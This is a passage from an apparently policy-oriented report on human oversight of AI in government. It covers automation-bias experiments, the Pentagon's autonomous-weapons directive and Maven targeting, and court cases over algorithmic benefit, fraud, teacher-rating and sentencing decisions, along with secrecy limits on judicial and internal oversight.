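### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a national-security version of these experiments with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. With an AI adviser, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory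 course might therefore make officials more inclined to follow an AI system.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. On the easier images, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent. Both groups also failed to switch to correct advice in roughly 45 per cent of trials, although this measure does not distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

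The cadets paid attention to how much testing and training the adviser had undergone, as a good reviewer should. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

These results are encouraging, but it is hard to know how far they apply in a command post. The cadets were volunteers from one compulsory course, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training made the difference. The experiment could not detect whether people fail to act when a system stays silent. It also required everyone to give an answer before seeing the advice, which is one of the few measures known to reduce over-reliance. An officer who sees a proposed target before forming his own view may well defer more than the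 cadets did.

### Do explanations improve a reviewer's judgement?

The studies available to Green in 2021 suggested that explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions better and could increase trust in wrong recommendations, even when the explanation had no connection to how the algorithm worked. Several of the policies in his survey nonetheless rely on explanations to make human review meaningful.

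Newer experiments have had more mixed results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time when it carried a supporting citation, compared with 34 per cent when it did not. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time when it carried a citation, compared with 92 per cent when it did not.

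Whether that is a good trade depends on how often each situation arises. If the whole difference is due to the citation, it leads physicians to the right decision in 43 more of every 100 cases where they were wrong and the model was right, and to the wrong decision in 57 more of every 100 cases where they were right and the model was wrong. The citation therefore does net good only if the first situation is more than about 1.3 times as common as the second (57/43). It probably is when a strong model advises a weak reviewer. The physicians still became much worse at catching the model's errors, which is the reason for having a reviewer.

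*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a better result on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants recovered from the AI's errors 27.5 per cent of the time when they saw only its answer, and 47.5 per cent of the time when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, they also agreed more often with correct answers, but they still missed more than half of the errors.

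*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which some participants read explanations that identified relevant passages of the evidence and how each supported the AI's verdict. They followed wrong advice no more often than participants who got no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) quotes a participant who could sometimes "spot errors in the AI's logic" by reading its explanations. But participants in that study reported using the explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48.1 per cent) than when it was right (55.5 per cent).

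An explanation plausibly helps when the reviewer can check it against something in front of her. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and a fact-checker can reread the quoted passage, but a busy physician may take a citation as proof without opening it. In a benefits office, a caseworker can check the file if a note says the March payslip is missing, but she has nothing to look up if a printout attributes 40 points to changes of address. *Show me the evidence* also warns that a system could make a false conclusion very persuasive by quoting evidence selectively.

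### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last updated in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop. A commander can satisfy the directive by assessing the area, deciding that using a weapon there would be lawful and safe, and launching it to find its own targets.

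The directive does not define what level of judgement is appropriate. It sets no minimum time for considering a target, no limit on how many targets one officer may approve in an hour and no list of what the officer must see first. One argument for flexible wording is that a ship's crew facing an incoming missile has seconds to decide, while staff planning to bomb a building may have weeks. But the wording gives an inspector general no numerical standard for deciding whether an officer exercised enough judgement.

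The directive's special approval process applies to autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, does not fit neatly into either category because it does not fire weapons. It analyses images and other data and proposes targets, an officer selects one, and a crew attacks it with an ordinary missile. Because a person selected the target, the missile is not autonomous, and the approval process may not cover the software that found the target. The officer counts as having selected the target even if he accepted the software's proposal after ten seconds.

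The general requirement of human judgement still covers the missile, and the law of war covers the attack. But the strictest controls apply to running language models inside autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, there is no public evidence that the department does this with any frontier model, while there are many reports of Claude being used in military operations. The directive is also only department policy, which the secretary can change as long as he notifies the defence committees within 30 days. Some members of Congress have introduced related bills.

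### How much time each target gets

*Newsweek*, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. If ten teams reviewed targets in parallel without a break, each target would get about 14 minutes. With a hundred teams, each would get 2 hours and 24 minutes.

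If a proper check takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Finishing in one day would require 21 teams working around the clock, or 42 teams working 12-hour shifts.

The number of reviewers is not public, so nobody outside the government can say which of these figures is closest. The rate of review may also differ from the rate of strikes, because planners may have examined many of the targets weeks before the war. Other evidence suggests that the staff was small. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. The 14-minute figure assumes that 20 people work in ten pairs around the clock. Many of the 2,000 were surely not checking targets, but a cut of that size leaves fewer people who might notice that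 something is wrong.

Outsiders can badly misjudge how quickly operators make decisions. According to Kahn and colleagues, early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge targets from a system called Lavender were probably incorrect, and the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important human decision was the commanders' earlier choice of those levels.

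The American policy group ARI has proposed that the law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. This would prevent purely reflexive approval, but five seconds is too short to find out whether a building is still a barracks. Participants in the aircraft experiments had at least seven seconds just to compare a few features of an outline with a guide.

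### Designing and measuring review

Human review can catch errors. Green cites an evaluation of Allegheny County's child-welfare tool in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. But he objects to assuming that review works. He wants agencies to produce evidence that it does before they adopt a system, and to abandon the system if they cannot.

The evidence favours having reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's, as the cadets did. It also favours dividing a question into smaller parts that people answer without seeing the model's answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's leading answers did much better on questions the model had got right, but no better on those it had got wrong. This lopsided pattern did not appear when people answered the smaller parts on their own. Both methods take time, so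 if an officer must judge each target before seeing the system's assessment, the military gives up part of the speed for which it bought the system.

An agency also has to measure whether the review works, and the override rate, the share of the system's decisions that a reviewer rejects, is a misleading measure. Some European guidance treats almost constant agreement with the system as a sign of rubber-stamping. But if a system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, a careful reviewer who rejects only those 20 has an override rate of 2 per cent. A careless reviewer who rejects 20 cases at random has the same rate, but on average catches fewer than one of the errors.

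A better test is to plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 35 out of 100, as the physicians did with wrong advice that carried a citation, the agency should expect about 13 of the system's 20 real errors to get through. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and somebody must stop them before they affect anyone. A benefits office could run this test every month. The military could run it in exercises, at the pace it expects in war, and give the results to its inspectors general.

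The Associated Press reported in May that some officers have doubts about the pace of adoption (*As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*, 2026). Future officers seem wary too. In the West Point survey, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by 7 percentage points, while more of the civilians agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

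A wary officer can still approve bad targets if his orders leave him no choice. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures may require personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The fault then lies with the commanders who wrote the procedures, and training the officer better will not correct it.

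## What can courts do about a decision nobody can explain?

A court can overturn a government decision only on grounds that the law recognises, and opacity alone is rarely one of them. A claimant who suspects that software has wronged her must instead argue that the agency took something from her without a fair procedure, gave inadequate reasons, acted arbitrarily or broke data-protection law. Claimants have won such cases against benefits agencies and a school district. Challenges to intelligence and military decisions usually end before a judge considers any evidence about how officials decided.

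### The grounds for a challenge

In the United States, the main ground for challenging such a decision is due process, the constitutional rule that government may not take a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedures. "Property" includes benefits a person already receives and a tenured teacher's job. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to decide how much procedure is due by weighing three factors: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost. Because the risk of a wrong decision counts, a system's error rate is legally relevant, and a judge can learn that a system is often wrong without learning how it works.

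Due process also requires agencies to give reasons. In 2015, a federal appeals court held in an Idaho home care case that a notice must explain the agency's action "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense", Courthouse News reported. This standard is close to Vredenburgh's view of explanation, since the agency must tell the claimant something she can respond to.

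Courts can also set aside arbitrary decisions. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, explains that American law makes agencies keep records and give reasons so that generalist judges can review experts without repeating their work. When judges look at the substance of a decision, they often ask whether it was plausible rather than whether it was correct. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they also judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. If an agency first runs LIME, a post-hoc explanation method, on a refused claim after the claimant sues, a court has good reason to disregard the result because it was not part of the agency's original reasons.

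### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. An assessor visits each person and fills in a form of about six pages, and software turns the answers into an annual budget. It starts with a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

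A person can do this arithmetic by hand, but participants could not find out why their budgets had fallen. According to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020), the state called its formula a trade secret. A lawyer for the participants recalled that appeals officials would say they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the result.

Sixteen people sued on behalf of about 3,600 participants. A court order published by Justia required the state to give participants, on request, unredacted copies of the budget spreadsheets, including earlier versions. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described what the lawsuit uncovered, much of it from sworn testimony by the state's analyst. The state built the tool from 733 of the 3,512 participants' records it started with, or 21 per cent. It excluded the rest because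 of errors and missing data; one record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. Staff estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 per cent of participants, but the state had never checked the actual number.

Idaho had also abolished a procedure in which staff reconsidered budgets by hand. They had raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. The tool's general error rate was probably lower, because people who asked for a second look probably had better grounds than most, but the state still gave up a check that often found budgets too low.

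The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property. He also rejected a claim of commercial secrecy. The state had barred participants from using the assessors' scoring booklet at appeal hearings because a publisher held the copyright, although a few points in the booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Under the *Mathews* test, he found that the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed the publisher's possible losses, which a court could reduce by limiting who saw the booklet and how much of it they saw.

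The judge ordered the state to write clear standards for appeals, give reasons when it refused to raise a budget, and make sure each participant had a competent helper before cutting their budget. The state also had to work with the participants' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. The ACLU of Idaho reports on its page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state had still not introduced a fair system years after a 2016 settlement, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

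Claimants in Arkansas won on a narrower ground. For about 17 years, nurses there had used their own judgement to set disabled people's hours of home care, commonly up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that sorted people into tiers with fixed hours. The claimants estimated that their hours fell by 43 per cent on average (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Justia). They described going without food and staying in soiled clothing, among other consequences, according to a case summary from Midpage (2017).

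The state had to announce changes to its rules, but its public notice had not mentioned the new method. The Arkansas Supreme Court therefore found in 2017 that the claimants were likely to win, and upheld a temporary order protecting their hours of care. In May 2018, a trial judge barred the state from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Judge* (2018). Neither court had to decide whether the algorithm was any good. But the lawsuit did reveal that the company that installed the tool had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced care for hundreds of people.

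An agency that loses in court because it failed to give notice can publish one and keep using the same system. Arkansas adopted an emergency rule that kept the formula in use, and the state's Supreme Court later voted five to two to overturn a finding that officials had been in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The state moved to another system in 2019. The claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, told The Markup that a new algorithmic assessment found about 30 per cent of previously eligible people ineligible.

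### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide by itself that claimants had committed fraud. The system followed rules that people had written. One rule, described in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, treated anyone who failed to return a questionnaire as guilty of fraud.

Grant Bauserman, for whom the main lawsuit is named, stopped receiving benefits in March 2014. That December the agency told him he owed $19,910. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that he protested on time through the agency's website, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it declared its findings void, and it later returned his money.

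The state then published a count of its errors, which agencies seldom do. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. In total, it reversed about 44,000, or 70 per cent. The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

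Most of the people the later review cleared had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. The software had often found a real overpayment and wrongly treated it as fraud. The cases investigators received may have differed from those the computer settled alone, so the comparison does not measure exactly how much the investigators helped. Even so, a human check that leaves 44 per cent of penalties unsound is a weak safeguard.

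In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state itself for damages when it violated their constitutional right to due process and no other adequate remedy existed. This eases the problem of many hands, because the state is responsible for what its agents do. Bauserman did not have to show whether an engineer, a manager or a contractor was most to blame. The dissenters objected that only the legislature may create such a right. The state settled for $20 million, though Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone wrongly accused qualified. An earlier ruling had required claimants to act within six months of losing their property.

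Other claimants sued individual officials in federal court and fared worse. In 2019 an appeals court let their case continue, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). But the trial judge refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the evidence showed that the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. In 2023 the appeals court dismissed the claims against the last two supervisors because qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they broke a rule that was already clearly established, and no earlier case had dealt with notices like these. The doctrine favours officials who adopt new technology, since courts are less likely to have ruled against newer practices.

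### Secret scores in Houston and Wisconsin

Houston's school district rated teachers with software from SAS. The software compared the progress of each teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. The district's board counted teachers with an index of −2 or lower as ineffective, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of its ineffective teachers.

SAS kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores, and that a teacher who tried to reproduce her own would fail. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, even with much greater access to the code than any teacher would get. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found ample support for the claim that teachers could not discover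 errors in the evidence against them. The judge reasoned that if a public body bases dismissals on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy, and he did not order SAS to publish its code.

The judge rejected the teachers' argument that the scores bore no rational relation to good teaching, because the constitutional test of rationality is very lenient. The teachers could therefore go to trial over the secrecy of the scores but not over their merit. The case settled before trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they could not independently test.

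A year before the Houston ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a different result in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case about the COMPAS reoffending score. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after a judge considered his score. He argued that he could not challenge the score's scientific validity because the company behind it kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores within certain limits. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into his score, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the score was only one of several considerations.

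The right to check inputs is of little use to people who don't know how each input affects the score. The woman in the housing case could confirm that she had moved three times and still not know that her moves had added 40 points. The Wisconsin court also ordered that judges receive written warnings about COMPAS. ProPublica reported that the justices noted research raising concerns about race, and also noted that Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population. A judge who reads such warnings may be more cautious, but cannot learn from them whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

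The Houston judge distinguished *Loomis* in a footnote, noting that the sentencing score had not been decisive. Agencies can easily infer that a score is safer in court if they call it advisory. Judges can guard against agencies merely calling a score advisory by asking how often decisions departed from it and what happened in those cases.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

European claimants can also rely on rights over their personal data and private life. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from several public bodies to flag people for possible benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, arguing that cheats could adapt their behaviour. The court held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human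 Rights because it lacked the transparency and safeguards needed to justify the intrusion.

Civil-society organisations brought the case and won without proving that SyRI had misjudged any particular person. This mattered because the system did not automatically notify the people it flagged. The government described SyRI as fairly simple software, but the court could not check this and counted that against the state.

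Five years later, the EU Court of Justice ruled on how much explanation an individual can demand. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and CK asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, for it. In Case C-203/22 (February 2025), the Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data in a form she could understand, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or data-protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

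The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed her result. An agency can do this even with a black box by altering the data and running the model again. But, like LIME, the explanation may show only the effect of a small change and miss the feature that added most to her score. Courts that accept such explanations will have to ask which changes the agency tried.

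CK's case concerned a private company, but the same regulation binds most public bodies, though it does not cover national security. The Court had already made it harder for public bodies to avoid these duties by having an official sign each decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on the score.

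### Decisions made with a language model

The disputes described so far were mostly about formulas and hand-written rules, and agencies have since gone beyond these. Caputo cites an official inventory in which US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Courts face a further difficulty when officials use a language model, because the reasons it writes for a refusal may not be what actually led to it.

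In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because evidence from the department's internal records showed that the reason was contrived. For a decision made with a language model, the equivalent records would be the prompts, the outputs and any changes that officials made before signing.

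A judge can treat the prompt officials gave a model as evidence of what they were trying to do, without knowing how the model reached its answers. Litigation over cancelled humanities grants has produced such evidence. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, put short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, was among the organisations that sued. In July 2025, before the details about ChatGPT emerged, a federal judge in New York provisionally blocked the cancellation of its members' grants on free-speech grounds.

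A judge can examine the prompt only if the agency has kept it. Examining it also helps less when the instruction is innocent. If an official asks a model whether a file supports a claim for housing benefit, and a remark in the file that the claimant is difficult influences the answer, the prompt reveals nothing improper. The judge would need results from testing the model on similar files with and without the remark.

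### Can judges understand the evidence?

Judges sometimes admit that they don't understand a case. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during deliberations over a technical pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." If judges usually responded this way, an agency could win in court by adopting a system too complicated for them to understand.

The cases against benefits agencies and Houston's schools suggest that judges can handle unexplained decisions when they get good evidence. The Idaho judge had to understand that the state had thrown away most of its data and never checked the results, and the Houston judge had to understand that an expert could not reproduce a score. Experts turned the technical disputes into questions that courts routinely answer, such as whether anyone had checked the work.

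Courts seem to be better at stopping a faulty system than at getting a good one. In the Idaho case, two experts disagreed about how to repair the budget tool. The judge told the parties to agree on a plan instead of choosing between the experts himself, and a long delay followed.

Expert evidence also depends on conditions that claimants cannot take for granted. In the successful American cases, people knew they had lost, or were at real risk of losing, money, care or a job, and they could trace the loss to a particular system. They could then use the court's power to make the government hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Collective lawsuits also helped by spreading the cost and challenging the system as well as its individual results. An appeal by one person seldom changes the algorithm, as Tech Policy Press points out. Litigation is expensive even with many claimants.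 The Idaho court awarded the claimants' lawyers $400,234 for four years' work, and the case was far from over.

When even full disclosure cannot explain a decision, the court must choose who bears the consequences. In The Hague, the state had to justify its system and lost partly because nobody outside the government could verify it. In Wisconsin, the burden fell on the defendant, and the court allowed the score to be used even though how it was calculated was secret. A judge does not need expertise in machine learning to decide who should bear the burden. Placing it on the agency is usually fairer, since the agency chose the system and could have demanded better evidence before using it.

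### Why security cases fail

A person can sue in an American federal court only if she has standing, meaning that she has suffered an injury or faces an imminent one. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. They argued that the government was likely to intercept their conversations with foreign clients and sources. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". The government did not have to disclose whether it was monitoring them.

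Such an injury is even harder to prove when a model selects whom to monitor. The Idaho participants each received a letter with a lower budget, but nobody tells people that software has ranked their messages as worth an analyst's time. Companies may have standing to challenge their own treatment, as in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, but they do not sue on behalf of the people a system has singled out.

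Claimants who do have standing may lose their evidence to the state-secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold information whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died when a military aircraft carrying secret equipment crashed, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Court upheld the Air Force's refusal to release it, although no judge had read it. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures, and critics found no details of the secret equipment in it. A judge who took the same approach in a case about an AI system could accept that the system's error rate is secret without finding out whether it works.

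Press coverage does not remove the privilege. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a detainee at Guantánamo Bay sought evidence from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. Journalists had reported on the prison, and the European Court of Human Rights had found that it existed. The Supreme Court still held that the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation, which could harm relations with foreign intelligence services. By the same reasoning, a claimant may be unable to question an integrator's engineers about the military's use of a certain model in an operation, even if newspapers have reported it. Contractors can also claim immunities of their own.

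Courts may refuse to review a decision even when the victim is known and the government admits making it. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, saying it was linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners said this was false and sued. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to decide who was right. It held that whether the president was justified in attacking a foreign target is a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. This reasoning applies whether a person or a machine proposed the target, so the owners of a building that the military bombed because of a database error would face the same obstacle.

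When judges do hear a military case, they give great weight to what officers tell them. Environmental groups concerned about whales persuaded lower courts to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted the disputed restrictions, relying heavily on senior officers' statements that these limits would harm training. Such deference assumes that the officers have relevant expertise. An officer can explain how a fleet trains, but may know no more than the judge about why a neural network identifies a particular building as a barracks.

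The No Fly List is a partial exception. People learn they are probably on it when an airline refuses to let them board, so they have an obvious injury. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon held that the government's procedure for challenging a listing violated due process. The government then began telling American citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the list, and sometimes summarising the reasons. An appeals court upheld the revised procedure in 2019, which let the government withhold much of the evidence. Security concerns alone therefore do not keep every case out of court, but this exception depends on an injury that the government cannot hide.

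### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court avoids several of these obstacles. Congress created it in 1978 to rule on requests to monitor suspected spies and other foreign agents inside the United States. The government has to apply to the court, so nobody needs to discover the surveillance and establish standing. The judges can read classified material, but they normally hear only from the government. Since 2015 they have been able to appoint outside advisers in important cases.

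Deeks expects the court to ask about an AI system's training data, parameters and error rates when the government seeks permission to monitor an individual. Faiza Patel, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, reviews Deeks's book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025). She accepts that the court could act as a check but is unsure it would require these details. She proposes that Congress require them in each application.

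Deeks's prediction is most plausible when a model's output is part of the evidence against the target. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and a match from a system that is wrong half the time would be weak evidence. But the model may be used earlier, to pick one name out of millions. If analysts then build a case against that person from conventional evidence, the application may never mention the model, and the judge will have no reason to ask about it.

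The court's own history gives some support to each of them. In early 2009 the government told the court that the National Security Agency had been checking telephone records against a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which only about 1,900 met the court's standard. The checks had gone on for more than two years, while the court approved the programme based on inaccurate descriptions. The agency later said that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design. Judge Reggie Walton responded to the disclosure by requiring the government, for months, to seek the court's approval for individual searches, except in emergencies. The court was willing to examine a technical system and restrict its use, as Deeks would expect. But it learned of the problem only when the government disclosed it, which supports Patel's proposal to make disclosure compulsory.

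Individual applications also cover only part of the surveillance. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government monitored nearly 300,000 foreign targets in 2024 without individual court orders. The court periodically reviews the general rules for choosing targets and handling the messages collected, including those exchanged with Americans. Patel suggests using these reviews to examine AI as well. They suit this better than individual applications because the judges could ask for test results covering thousands of selections. She also wants Congress to require the government to consider declassifying important opinions about AI, as it already must for opinions that interpret the law in novel or significant ways.

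The court's authority covers only surveillance. The military does not need an American court's approval before it attacks a target, and the political-question doctrine will usually prevent courts from reviewing the choice of target afterwards.

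## How does secrecy weaken the checks inside government?

Lawyers, inspectors and weapons testers inside the executive branch can ask about a secret AI system without the legal standing that a lawsuit requires. Many hold security clearances, and they can object before the system harms anyone. Because courts seldom review intelligence and military decisions, control over those decisions depends heavily on these officials and on what they tell Congress. Secrecy limits which files they may open, and they can learn less from those files when the AI system is hard to understand. Several of their offices have also lost staff or leaders since the start of 2025.

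### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks argues in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI will weaken checks that secrecy has already strained. She also discusses the argument in a podcast, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja's *The Double Black Box* (2025).

Deeks starts with ordinary secrecy. Governments make many security decisions in private because the decisions draw on intelligence and technology that they must hide from adversaries, and hiding these things from adversaries also means hiding them from citizens. This secrecy makes it harder to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently, to make them justify their decisions, and to hold them accountable. Deeks chose these four values because people who disagree about what the government should do can still agree on them.

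Secrecy also keeps officials from knowing what other officials are doing. A Justice Department lawyer working on a case about nuclear secrets gets access to those secrets but not to information about a counter-terrorism operation elsewhere. Only a few senior people can see almost everything. Alan Rozenshtein, the interviewer, who once did similar legal work in government, recalled having no idea what was happening two feet in front of him.

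Agencies are now using neural networks in these secret processes, which hides the reasoning behind decisions that are already secret. Deeks doubts that better explanation tools will solve this soon.

Overseers can often work around secrecy or opacity when they face only one of them. If a spy agency secretly ranks suspects with a short list of hand-written rules, a cleared inspector can read the rules and question whoever wrote them. If a city openly uses a neural network to rank benefit claims, nobody can follow the network's reasoning, but journalists and academics can compare its scores with what happened later, as *ProPublica* did with COMPAS. When a spy agency secretly uses a neural network, the inspector cannot follow its reasoning, and the academics who could test it do not know it exists. The inspector could hire one of them, but that person would need a clearance, permission to see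 the programme and a secure computer for the tests.

Deeks's argument is mostly a prediction, but the surveillance court's experience in 2009 supports it. Nobody at the National Security Agency fully understood the telephone-records system, even though it only matched numbers against a list. Ordinary complexity can therefore keep overseers from checking a secret system, even one that uses no machine learning.

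Rozenshtein objected that people are black boxes too, much as Zerilli and colleagues argue. Deeks replied that Congress can call in a treasury secretary and keep asking questions until it gets something close to the truth, which is harder to do with a machine.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing a military system's weaknesses could get people killed. If the Pentagon disclosed that its image-recognition software misses vehicles under a certain kind of netting, an enemy would use that netting. With a table of error rates by terrain, the enemy would know where to hide. Training images might reveal what a satellite can see. A suspect who learned which habits raised his score could change them. The Dutch government made a similar argument about benefit cheats in the SyRI case, and the argument is stronger when the adversary is a foreign army that can spend years exploiting a single flaw.

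Deeks accepts that governments need some of this secrecy. As Patel describes it, the "radical transparency" Deeks calls for is mainly about policy. The military would explain why it uses AI in its decisions, how it will comply with international law and perhaps how it tests data and trains staff to resist automation bias. An enemy would gain little from this. Patel worries that such statements could be boilerplate.

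Patel wants more specific disclosure and cites the surveillance court as evidence that it is possible. After Congress required the government to review the court's important opinions for release, the public could read redacted versions and learn about certain programmes the government had hidden for years, including how they worked and whether agencies had obeyed the court. Patel infers that the government could also reveal more about its security AI than people commonly assume.

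The comparison works well for rules and violations. A court can publish an opinion revealing that an agency searched records it had no right to search, without naming the people in those records. The comparison works less well for performance figures, because they can show an enemy where a system is weak. An agency could still publish that an independent tester had examined a system and whether the system had passed, without revealing where it fails.

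The danger from adversaries is a much weaker reason for keeping information from cleared overseers. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, so agencies restrict access even among people with clearances. But an agency that restricts its own inspectors in this way gives up a check on its errors for a small reduction in that risk.

### Lawyers and the training data

Before an operation happens, agency lawyers are supposed to decide whether it is lawful. Patel reports Deeks's argument that these lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train security algorithms, especially when private contractors do the training.

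Suppose an agency wants to use a model that identifies members of an armed group from phone records. The agency's lawyer needs to know whether the records include Americans' calls, whether the law under which the government collected them permits this use, and who decided that the people in the training examples were members. If the agency trained the model, she can ask colleagues, although need-to-know rules may stop them from answering. If a contractor trained it, the answers may be in the company's files, and the contract may give her no right to see them. Deeks also warns that companies could be careless or untruthful about their data, or refuse to share it.

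The Air Force told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that its contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Better contracts would help, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon was among four agencies that did not require staff to collect lessons about matters such as data rights and testing from earlier AI purchases.

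Deeks wants lawyers involved before anyone builds a system. She doubts this happens now, because agencies buy so many of their tools ready-made, and she fears lawyers will be left on "cleanup duty" once problems appear.

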